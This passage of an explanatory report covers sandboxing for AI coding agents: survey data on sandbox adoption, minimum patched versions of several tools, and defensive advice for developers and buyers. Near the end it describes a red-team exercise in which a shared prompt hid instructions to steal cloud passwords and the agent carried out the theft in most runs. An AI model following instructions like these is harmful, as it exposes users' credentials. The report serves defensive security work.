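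None of the papers on these defences reran Pillar's seven attacks. Rashidi's survey also found that almost nobody in the wider research compares isolation systems and permission systems on a shared set of tests. The table can help a maker choose a combination of defences, but it can't show which is best. On the available evidence, the most promising combination is a microVM with a private daemon and a copy of the project, plus a review that highlights files the host might run.

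### How many developers run a sandbox at all?

A good design protects nobody who doesn't use it. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, 68 of whom used coding agents.

| Use of an isolated environment for coding agents | People | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis found respondents through personal contacts, Georgia Tech and a start-up community in Zurich, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis calls the survey informal and thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. That is likely true of the separate products that most of the 26 named, such as Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine.

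Usage is less clear for the sandboxes built into coding tools. Seven of the 35 people who said they had "never" used an isolated environment explained that the one in their coding agent was sufficient, so they may well have been running a sandbox. Counting them would raise the share who have used one to 49%. Cursor's and Codex's sandboxes are also on by default, so some users may not know they have one.

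Of the 35, 21 had never considered a sandbox and 11 knew of no good option, while only four had looked into one and found it too difficult. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set everything up again and eight about networking, but only four about speed. Makers might therefore gain more from turning a sandbox on by default and making it work with existing projects than from speeding it up.

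### What developers and buyers can do

The first step is to update. These are the oldest versions that contain the known fixes, and the newest release is a better choice.

| Tool | Minimum version | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3.1.2 | Leave the sandbox's network access off unless a task needs it |
| Codex | 0.95.0, or a current version for the Docker fix | Keep local connections to Docker blocked |
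| Gemini CLI | No fix reported | Switch the sandbox on, and close Docker while the agent has network access |
| Antigravity | No fix reported | Use the strictest mode, and require approval for commands |
| Claude Code | 2.0.65 | Switch the sandbox on |

The version for Claude Code comes from Rashidi and covers the two flaws that took effect before the trust prompt.

It is safest to open an unfamiliar project in the editor's restricted mode first, without trusting the folder, and to read it there. If an agent has to work on the project, it is better to run the agent in a cloud service or a virtual machine with its own copy than on the developer's computer. Either one should hold only the passwords the task needs. If the agent works in a folder shared with the developer's computer, the developer should keep the project closed in the editor there until they have checked the agent's changes.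 Before building, committing or reopening the project, they should check hooks, editor tasks, build scripts and the settings of other coding agents most closely. They should also check the changes before restarting the editor at the agent's request.

Prompts from other people need the same caution as their code. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that hid instructions to steal cloud passwords among ordinary set-up steps. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, little marked them as malicious, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped.

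For companies choosing a tool, Cohen and colleagues suggest asking its maker:

- what the agent can write, and which programs on the host trust those files
- which local daemons the agent can reach
- which commands skip approval, and why
- whether the rules go by a command's name, by file location or by what the command actually does
- whether the tool can tell the agent's files from the user's
- what the tool records when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote

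The question of which programs trust the agent's files is probably the hardest to answer, because the answer depends on the extensions each developer has installed. A buyer could ask the maker to answer for a standard installation of a named version, then repeat the question for every extension the buyer's company allows.
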